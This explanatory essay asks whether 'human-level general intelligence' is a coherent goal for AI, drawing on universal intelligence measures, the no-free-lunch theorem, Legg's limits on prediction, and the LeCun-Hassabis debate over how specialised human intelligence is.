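# Whether human-level general intelligence is a coherent target, given human limits in prediction and generalisation

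## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad abilities, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. It has no generally accepted definition, but most definitions compare the system with people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Demis Hassabis, the head of the Google DeepMind laboratory, describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

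The comparison is puzzling, because people are poor at several things that look central to intelligence. They often forecast events badly, adjust their beliefs too much or too little in response to evidence, and fail to apply what they learned from one problem to another. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, illustrates the puzzle with a story. A technology company announces that it has built a human-level AI and invites you to try it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The makers reply that the system is human-level because most people can't do those things either. Few customers would accept this explanation, but it is hard to say which word in "human-level artificial intelligence" the makers have misused.

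### The argument

Critics of AGI have built an argument on this puzzle. Put together from its various versions, it has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A general intelligence predicts well and generalises widely. (To generalise is to use what one learned in some cases to succeed in cases one has not met before.)
2. Humans do neither well.
3. So humans are not general intelligences.
4. So "human-level general intelligence" is either a contradiction or a target with its bar in the wrong place.

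Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, is the best-known advocate of a link between intelligence and prediction. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and planning with those predictions. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser reports a different link from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Language models train on one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, but doing that well takes considerable knowledge of the world. Agüera y Arcas thinks this is why the early models were already general.

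The link with generalisation comes mostly from the AI researcher François Chollet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, after allowing for what was built in, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks lie from that experience. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because engineers can raise it as far as they like by adding prior knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it. We can reasonably infer that this person could learn much else, but we can't infer the same about a chess program from its strong play.

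*What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" made by joining the best narrow programs together. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. Individual people are also terrible or mediocre at most tasks and far above average at only a few, but the kludge would lack the ability to generalise, meaning to carry learning from one domain into another. If people turned out to have little of that ability, the difference between a person and the kludge would shrink, and premise 2 would start to have force.

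Evidence for premise 2 must concern the same abilities as premise 1. LeCun means predictions that guide action in the physical world, where he holds that any cat can do things robots still cannot. A person may be very good at such predictions and bad at estimating the chance of a war next year, so bad estimates of that kind do not show that people are bad at prediction in LeCun's sense.

Conclusion 3 follows only if "well" and "widely" mean the same in both premises. Humans do very well compared with other animals or a chess program, but they fail by the standard of an ideal reasoner, as does every other finite system. Premise 1 seems most plausible with a modest standard and premise 2 with a strict one, so anyone who accepts both should check that they are applying the same standard to each.

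People who accept conclusion 3 disagree about what follows from it. Yampolskiy keeps "AGI" as the name for a system that could learn anything learnable, and infers that a merely human-level AI would not qualify. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, would rather drop the word "general". They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, measured by how fast a system learns new tasks. Hassabis rejects conclusion 3 itself and maintains that human brains are "extremely general".

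### Four meanings of "incoherent target"

Conclusion 4 covers more than one complaint. Different critics who call AGI incoherent might mean that the target is self-contradictory, indeterminate, unattainable, or not worth aiming at.

A target is self-contradictory if its description conflicts with itself, as "a fully general mind with exactly the range of a human one" does if the human range is less than fully general. Chollet grants that human cognition is "general" only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction of terms. Their objection is right if generality is all or nothing. But if generality comes in degrees, as Chollet holds, "general in a limited sense" is no more contradictory than "large for a mouse".

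A target is indeterminate if it leaves open what would count as hitting it. For example, "a system that writes as well as a person" could mean as well as a schoolchild or as well as a novelist. Majumdar (2026) raises this objection to "human-level intelligence" in *The Relativity of AGI*. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is no standard set of tasks for comparing them with a machine, no agreed way of adding up their abilities, and no fixed budget of time and resources. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". Of the four complaints, this one has the most obvious remedy, which is to state the people, the tasks and the conditions. Majumdar's formal treatment does something similar by tying every claim of AGI to a family of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a measure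 of performance and a budget. Majumdar considers claims that leave these out undefined rather than false.

A target can be clear and consistent but still unattainable. One example is a program that solves every problem anyone could pose. Some of those problems amount to deciding whether a given program will ever stop running, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Majumdar uses this result to rule out AGI defined as universal problem solving. The result does not show that human-level intelligence is unattainable, since billions of people already have it.

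A target can be consistent, definite and achievable but still not worth pursuing, such as a machine that does sums as slowly and unreliably as a tired clerk. This is partly what Goldfeder and colleagues mean when they call mimicking humans "far too limited a goal". Ben Goertzel, a researcher who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, told Musser more mildly that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

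An objection can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. If people forecast badly, a machine can match them more easily, so their poor forecasting cannot show that the human level is unattainable. It gives some reason to aim higher, but it supports the charge of self-contradiction only if we also assume that anything general must forecast well by some demanding standard. A definition can also fail in more than one way. Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's wording twice in their table of failed definitions, once as inconsistent, because economically valuable work is only a subset of all tasks, and once as impossible to assess, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

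### How "human-level AI" and "AGI" became one term

The comparison with humans is much older than the word "general". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, so the pass mark was a human score. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply comes after about thirty seconds and is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. A machine playing to win has to be slow at arithmetic and sometimes wrong, because a person would be.

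Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it very differently from a person. He replied that this need not worry us if a machine can play the imitation game satisfactorily. Success would therefore be enough, but failure would prove little. Chollet reads the game as a device in a philosophical argument and regrets that later researchers took it for the goal of their field.

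Researchers also tried using single feats as markers of human-level intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, later beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of "AGI" to frustration with projects like Deep Blue in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers wanted to return to building broadly capable, humanlike machines. The word "general" distinguished this goal from "narrow" AI and did not imply that humans can do everything.

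Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* is a first-hand account of the name. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", about AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel doubted the word "general" from early on, since no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but thought that some systems could still be more general than others. Years before LeCun's attack, the term's most active promoter had thus conceded a good part of conclusion 3, and did not think the concession fatal.

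Also in 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". Nilsson wrote of "human-level" AI and did not use the term AGI. To pass, programs must be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. Nilsson later relaxed this to having the capability to automate those jobs, whether or not anyone does so, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway. Unlike Turing's game, the employment test gives a machine no reason to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to seem human. It also requires more than one person's range of skills, since, as MIRI remarks, probably no single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations.

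The two vocabularies soon merged. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's goal as the working goal for AGI. Their opening sentence shortened "human-level artificial general intelligence" to "AGI", making human level part of the term's meaning. They also admitted that people's abilities vary so much that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible. This is the complaint about indeterminacy, and they made it even though they wanted to build AGI. A year later, MIRI's essay equated Nilsson's "human-level AI" with what its author had been calling AGI. By 2021, Yampolskiy reported that writers used the two terms interchangeably, and he wrote to separate them again.

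Companies adopted the economic part of Nilsson's test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the jobs. Mitchell notes that common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, and then narrowed again to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly went further and defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate more than $100 billion in profits. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, cite this figure as separating the term from any claim about capability.

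In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Brockman believed that the model qualified as AGI. Days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

### Two readings of "human-level"

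On the floor reading, a "human-level" system must be at least as good as people but need not share their weaknesses. On the profile reading, it must have the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people. Nilsson's employment test uses the floor reading. The makers in Yampolskiy's story rely on the profile reading when they excuse their machine's failure at multiplication because most people would fail too. Subasioglu and Subasioglu similarly distinguish thinking as well as humans do from thinking in the way humans do, and point out that a system could do either without the other.

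## Why no finite mind can be good at every possible task

Under premise 1 of the critics' argument, a general intelligence must generalise widely. Some critics conclude that humans are not general by holding them to the widest possible standard, which covers every possible task. We should first ask whether anything else could meet that standard.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter gave the standard a precise form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent chooses actions, and after each one the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses how many heads will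 come up. If the coins are fair, the agent should guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. With some imagination, you can describe almost any game, exam or job in this way.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ))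 halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the weight of one that takes 10.

Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because if infinitely many environments all had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. If intelligent agents prefer simple hypotheses, a measure of intelligence should reward that preference on average, and this one does so by giving simple environments more weight.

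Legg and Hutter's measure ranks some familiar systems sensibly. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight in the measure, and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all other environments. It ranks below a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards and mostly repeats them. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain deals with information from human sense organs, and Legg and Hutter think some learning algorithms might score higher.

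Nobody can settle the matter by calculation, because no program can compute K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one with a given output, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to find out whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but any such test only estimates the score. Hutter's AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is not computable either.

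The weighting is also open to dispute. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at 100 or below. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. K, the length of the shortest program, also depends on the programming language, or strictly on the "reference machine" that runs the program. In a language with the rules of chess built in, chess would be a very simple environment and Deep Blue would score well. Legg and Hutter saw that the choice of language could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is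 "entirely subjective".

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even a very intelligent agent must do badly in some environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". If you answer "yes", you get the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is answering "yes" every time. The questioner shoots the player at the thirteenth "yes", so a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have survived by answering "no".

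The no-free-lunch theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, concerns search algorithms, which look for the best value of a function by trying inputs one after another. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that the theorem averages performance over all functions from one finite set to another, giving each function equal weight. Under those assumptions, every search algorithm performs equally well on average. An algorithm that tries to go downhill is no better at finding low points than one that tries to go uphill.

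Wolpert had proved a similar theorem about learning from examples a year earlier, and a small case shows why it holds. Suppose the inputs are the 8 strings of three bits, from 000 to 111. A yes/no function gives one answer for each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. A learner has seen the answers for five inputs: "no" for 000, 001, 010 and 011, and "yes" for 100. Eight functions fit these answers, one for each way of filling in the three that are missing. Learner A follows the obvious pattern, that the answer is "yes" whenever the first bit is 1, and predicts "yes" for all three missing inputs. Learner B goes against the pattern and predicts "no" for all three.

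| Answer for 101 | Answer for 110 | Answer for 111 | A's correct predictions | B's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 3 |

Each learner makes 12 correct predictions out of 24. No other learner could do better, because for each missing input four of the eight functions give "yes" and four give "no", so any prediction is right half the time. The same holds whichever five inputs the learner sees and whatever the answers are. Every learner therefore gets 50% of unseen cases right, averaged over all 256 functions. If all functions are equally likely, the answers a learner has seen carry no information about the ones it hasn't.

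A procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem also applies to an AI that contains many algorithms and chooses among them, contrary to Yampolskiy's suggestion that such an AI could escape it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates this with two scientists who have the same set of learning methods. Both test the methods on held-out data, but one then uses the method that did best and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all functions, the second scientist does as well as the first.

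### Does the theorem rule out general intelligence?

Goldfeder and colleagues think this theorem refutes any definition of AGI that claims true generality, because no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem. That premise is correct, but it weakens such definitions much less than they suppose.

The 50% result depends on giving all functions equal weight. In 2007, Legg and Hutter answered the objection by pointing out that their measure uses a non-uniform weighting, so the theorem does not apply to it. Chollet, quoted by Yampolskiy, notes that "every possible problem" in the theorem refers to a uniform distribution, which the tasks that matter in our universe would not fit. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for algorithms to tie on a finite set of equally likely functions. The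 set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the outputs among the inputs of any function in the set gives another function in the set. They show that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to satisfy this condition. Some non-uniform weightings also produce a tie, but only under special conditions.

If a dataset's answers are chosen uniformly at random, they can almost never be compressed much. But in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks could compress the answers in most of the real datasets they tested, often by a large factor. They also took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still learned to predict well, although the data had no spatial structure. The researchers conclude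 that real problems from very different fields share a bias towards simplicity, and that a single learner with the same bias can handle many of them.

If the theorem rules out AGI, it also rules out the goal Goldfeder and colleagues would put in its place, a system that adapts quickly to new tasks. When all functions are equally likely, a specialist does no better than a generalist on unseen cases, and a fast learner does no better than a system that never learns. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only useful tasks, which is sensible, but defenders of AGI can do the same. Being best at every problem is also a strange requirement for general intelligence. A person who can cook, drive and keep accounts has a fairly general set of skills even if someone else is better at each of them.

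Wolpert warns against taking too much comfort from replies of this kind. He argues that an algorithm does well when it matches the distribution of problems it faces, and that we can't tell from the distribution's non-uniformity alone which algorithms match it. He never proposed the uniform distribution as a description of the world. He treats appeals to Occam's razor as assumptions about the distribution, which may well be true but don't follow from the mathematics. I think the theorem's main lesson for AGI is that a mind can be good at a wide range of tasks only if its built-in expectations suit those tasks, and we have to find out by observation whether they do.

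### A limit that needs no equal weighting

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves another result, which does rule out universality and assumes nothing about how likely different problems are.

A predictor here is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and predicts the next one. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, you can construct a sequence on which it is always wrong by repeatedly running it and writing down the opposite of its prediction. For example, if a predictor starts by predicting 0 and after that always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the construction gives the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

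The constructed sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the recipe adds only a few instructions to the predictor's program. Another predictor can learn the sequence by running the recipe and copying the output. So no program can learn every sequence that some program can learn. Legg also shows that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to a given complexity must be at least about that complex itself, and that predictors of roughly that complexity exist. These results hold even with unlimited time and data. A larger mind can therefore learn more of these sequences than a smaller one, but no finite mind can learn them all.

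Such a failure lowers an agent's universal intelligence less when the sequence is more complex. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits fails only on more complex ones, each of which has a weight below roughly 2^(−1000). An agent that is not universal can therefore still be good at many tasks.

### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that directs finite energy towards a finite set of tasks can reasonably be expected to outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the energy for each task then approaches zero. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, although they present it as a restatement, because it assumes nothing about how likely different functions are. The replies to the theorem therefore do not answer it.

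If a system divides a fixed amount of energy equally among n tasks, each task's share approaches zero as n grows. But the system could instead give half its energy to the first task, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so that every task gets some. Tasks far down the list would get very little, so the system would not be good at all of them. It could still do well on an average that gives those tasks little weight, such as Legg and Hutter's.

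A more serious problem is the assumption that each task needs its own supply of energy. Someone who has learned to add can do infinitely many sums without having studied each one. Legg gives an extreme case, a predictor that always predicts 0. It learns every sequence that is all zeros from some point on, and there are infinitely many of these, some far more complex than the predictor. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and rightly add that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity. How much a mind loses by being a generalist therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common, and we cannot work that out by dividing a finite supply of energy by an infinite number of tasks.

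The argument also treats being able to do many tasks as if it meant having to do them all. A doctor who could treat any of a thousand diseases doesn't have to treat all of them today. Similarly, Legg and Hutter's sum covers what an agent would achieve if it were placed in each environment, and the agent never has to divide its effort among them. Goldfeder and colleagues classify the definition as "not feasible" because strong ability across so many environments would take more than finite resources. That would be a good objection if the definition demanded a perfect score, but it has no pass mark, and a high score requires doing well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones.

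Given the same resources, a system devoted to folding proteins will probably fold them better than one that must also do unrelated tasks such as laundry. This trade-off fits Legg's result that a predictor with a wider range must be more complex. It is a good reason to build specialists for important jobs, but it does not show that a system with a wide range is impossible.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

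If "general" cannot mean good at everything, it has to mean good at some range of tasks, and anyone who uses the word should be able to say which tasks. Majumdar therefore requires every claim of AGI to state a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. For an office assistant, the family of tasks might be everything clerks do at a computer, and the distribution might be how often each job comes up. The measure might be the share of jobs done without error, and the budget might be one hour per job on an ordinary laptop.

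Majumdar scores a system's generality by its expected performance on a task drawn from the distribution. His definition of AGI also includes a breadth condition, which requires the system to reach a stated level of performance on all but a small, stated share of the tasks, by weight. Other conditions require it to learn new tasks within the budget, benefit from earlier tasks, and accurately estimate its chance of success.

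The task weights can decide which of two systems counts as more general. Suppose the family contains only translation and cooking, each scored from 0 to 1. Agent A scores 0.9 at translation and 0.3 at cooking, while Agent B scores 0.6 at both.

| Weight on translation | Weight on cooking | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.60 |

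A is ahead in the first row and B in the last, although neither agent has changed. B could reasonably be called more general because its abilities are more even, but anyone who uses "general" in this sense needs to say that they are measuring evenness rather than the average.

Some of the strong conclusions Majumdar draws from this framework go further than his proofs. He proves that a system can count as an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof compares a distribution that puts all its weight on a task the system does well with one that puts all its weight on a task it does badly. It does not show that the verdict would change under any reweighting that someone might seriously propose. For some systems, the verdict never changes. Agent B scores 0.6 on each of the two tasks, so its average is above 0.5 however we weight them. Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest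 average over all weightings of a finite family equals its score on its worst task. A system that does no task in the family badly therefore qualifies for breadth under any weighting, although this still depends on which tasks are in the family.

He also writes that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, but his theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 2%. Moving 1% of the total weight onto a task it fails raises its failure rate to about 3%, so it still qualifies.

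He also proves that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The proof rests on Rice's theorem, that no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of all programs. The same limit applies to questions unrelated to AGI, such as whether a program ever prints the letter "a". We can still test a particular system on a sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds.

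The relational definition does not depend on the stronger claims. When a system is very good at some tasks and very bad at others, as people and current AI systems are, its generality is undefined until someone chooses which tasks to count and how much weight to give each.

### Humans and other finite systems

Yampolskiy argues that humans are not general intelligences because machines can learn some things that no human can. No computer program meets this standard either. Legg shows that reversing each of a program's predictions produces a sequence that the program cannot learn but another program can. Yampolskiy limits the requirement to what an agent can learn efficiently, but reversing a prediction takes almost no extra time, so the AGI he contrasts with humans would still fail his test.

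Majumdar's claim about humans has a similar weakness. He writes that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality, because their competence reflects the narrow range of tasks to which nature and culture have adapted them. But in his framework every system's competence depends on a distribution of tasks. Whether humans are general in his sense must therefore depend on the family, the weights, the measure and the budget, and he does not specify these when he makes the claim.

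Humans are certainly not universal, and neither are cats, chess programs or any computer that anyone will build. If a general intelligence has to be universal, conclusion 3 is true, but only because no finite system is a general intelligence, so we learn nothing about humans in particular. To show that humans lack something another finite mind could have, a critic must choose a narrower range of tasks, explain why a general intelligence should be good at them, and show that humans are not.

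## Whether human intelligence is specialised or general

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." According to The Decoder, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

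Hassabis and LeCun agree on more than this exchange suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that no system could be completely general. He objects to the term AGI, but has no doubt that machines will eventually match people "in all domains, including science". They still disagree about whether human abilities are broad or narrow by a standard that a finite mind could meet.

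### Blind spots

LeCun argued in 2019, in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, that people seem general to themselves because they can't notice problems they are unable to think of. They are general over everything they can apprehend, but a great deal may lie outside that. He gave a body of gas as an example. We can measure its pressure and temperature and write an equation that links them, but these few numbers leave out the position and velocity of every molecule. The molecules may be moving in some highly structured way that our brains aren't wired to perceive. Yampolskiy quotes a similar thought from the mathematician Richard Hamming, that since dogs smell odours we can't, there may also be thoughts we can't think.

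This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of being general, but it isn't evidence that we are narrow, because a mind with very few blind spots would feel the same. People have also discovered many things they can't perceive. We can't hear most bats' sonar, but biologists worked out that it exists and built microphones to detect it. Physicists worked out that gases consist of molecules long before anyone could see one, and they can say exactly which facts about the molecules they don't know.

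In his conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun instead uses the gas law to illustrate how science works. Scientists look for a description that leaves out the details they can't predict, and LeCun thinks this is at the root of intelligence too. If so, ignoring the individual molecules is a success rather than a defect. There could still be problems that no human could formulate, but nobody can give an example of one, so we can't estimate how many there are.

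### Chess

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by the standards of humans, who are all bad at it. He plays poorly compared with the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. LeCun attributes human weakness at chess to the brain's architecture, which lacks the speed and memory to search the huge tree of possible moves that strong play requires. He tells Manyika that if humans had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess.

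But the gadget can only play chess. A cheap calculator beats any mathematician at arithmetic, and nobody concludes that the mathematician has the narrower mind. We should expect a generalist to lose to a specialist, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves argue later in the same paper that specialised systems outperform general ones with the same resources. Saying that Carlsen isn't "objectively" good doesn't help much either, because today's best programs may look just as weak beside later ones, and by that standard they wouldn't be objectively good.

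Chess is more useful to the critics as part of a pattern called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Walking is easy for people but hard for robots, while chess is hard for people but turned out to be much easier for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues explain this by evolution, which made us good at whatever our ancestors needed to survive. That plausibly explains why human abilities are uneven, but it doesn't show that we have only a few of them.

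Hassabis draws the opposite lesson from chess. He is impressed that people invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that we adapt superbly, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Chess, calculus and aircraft design fit into that range only if we describe it very loosely, for example as "tasks that involve planning and reasoning about objects", which is too broad to count as a narrow specialism.

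### The scrambled optic nerve

Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. LeCun imagines cutting one optic nerve and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still gets through, but signals from neighbouring points in the world now arrive at distant places in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun says there is "no way in hell" that you would learn to see as well as you do now, even if he did this to you in infancy. The brain's wiring is suited to input in which neighbouring points belong together, and he counts this as a specialisation.

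Nobody has tried this on a person, but some experiments come fairly close. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported redirecting the optic fibres of newborn ferrets into the brain's hearing pathway. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to respond to lights. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, and within about a week he could get around fairly well. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair that converted a camera's picture into a grid of 400 vibrating points against the sitter's back. With practice, blind people could recognise objects with it.

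These results show that the brain can use information that arrives by a very unusual route. They don't refute LeCun, because neighbouring points stayed together in every case. Turning the view upside down kept its layout intact, the chair reproduced the picture's layout on the skin, and the ferrets' redirected fibres kept a roughly orderly map of what the eye saw. LeCun is probably right that fully scrambling the points would do lasting damage to a person's sight.

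The visual cortex is specialised for ordinary images, but people could still solve the scramble in other ways. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so fibres that tend to be active together were probably neighbours before the operation. A programmer with a long recording of the signals could use this to work out the original order.

The specialisation probably also helps the brain learn from fewer examples. An artificial network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer has no built-in information about which inputs are neighbours, so it learns equally well from scrambled and unscrambled pictures. Such networks typically need more examples to learn to recognise things than networks that first process small patches, as the visual cortex does. An infant with the less specialised brain would be unaffected by LeCun's trick but would probably learn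 to see more slowly.

### Tasks that people do badly

Chollet thinks the human mind is unsuited to most conceivable tasks, such as planning more than a few years ahead or multiplying 10-digit numbers, which takes more working memory than we have. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet adds that people are "effectively unable to handle 4D and higher", meaning spaces with four or more dimensions.

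Chollet's most surprising example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. People can find nearly optimal routes by eye when there are few points. Chollet writes that they become very bad at it when asked for the longest route instead, and do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. Yampolskiy's quotation of this claim cites MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*. The study's abstract describes two experiments, with 10 and 20 points, but it defines the task as finding the shortest path and does not mention a longest-path task. The claim about shortest routes has better support, since MacGregor notes that people's routes are better than those produced by always moving to the nearest unvisited point. The longest-route claim may still be true, but it should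 carry little weight until someone identifies its source.

Even if that is true, anyone who has read the previous paragraph now knows the farthest-point rule and could match its performance with a ruler. People can multiply two 10-digit numbers on paper using 100 one-digit multiplications and some adding. They can also reason about four-dimensional space without being able to picture it. The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, the diagonal of a cube is √3, and the same formula gives √4, or 2, for a four-dimensional cube. In each case people do badly when they rely on working memory or perception, and much better once they have learned a method. Planning many years ahead is different, because no method of calculation makes up for not knowing what will happen.

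### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. To prove that humans are not general, he therefore needs only one task that some agent can learn and no human can. He offers several that software already performs: estimating what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, extracting passwords from the sound of typing, and predicting from a photograph of the retina whether a person smokes. He adds that humans must attempt these tasks without computers.

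The logic is valid, but these examples show only that programs learned the tasks, not that people trained hard at them and failed. Yampolskiy suggests filling this gap by estimating how fast an average person works and showing that even a life of 120 years would be too short to learn the task. A similar calculation applies to running a program by hand. If analysing one photograph takes a billion multiplications, and a person does one every ten seconds without sleeping, the job takes about 317 years. A person therefore couldn't do the task the way the program does, but might still learn to use some other cue in the photograph that works nearly as well.

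Yampolskiy's definition is a bigger problem than his examples. Legg's construction with reversed predictions showed that no program can meet it, including the superset of all narrow AIs that he pictures as a true AGI. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) similarly finds that any entity scored on a potentially infinite set of problems gets approximately zero.

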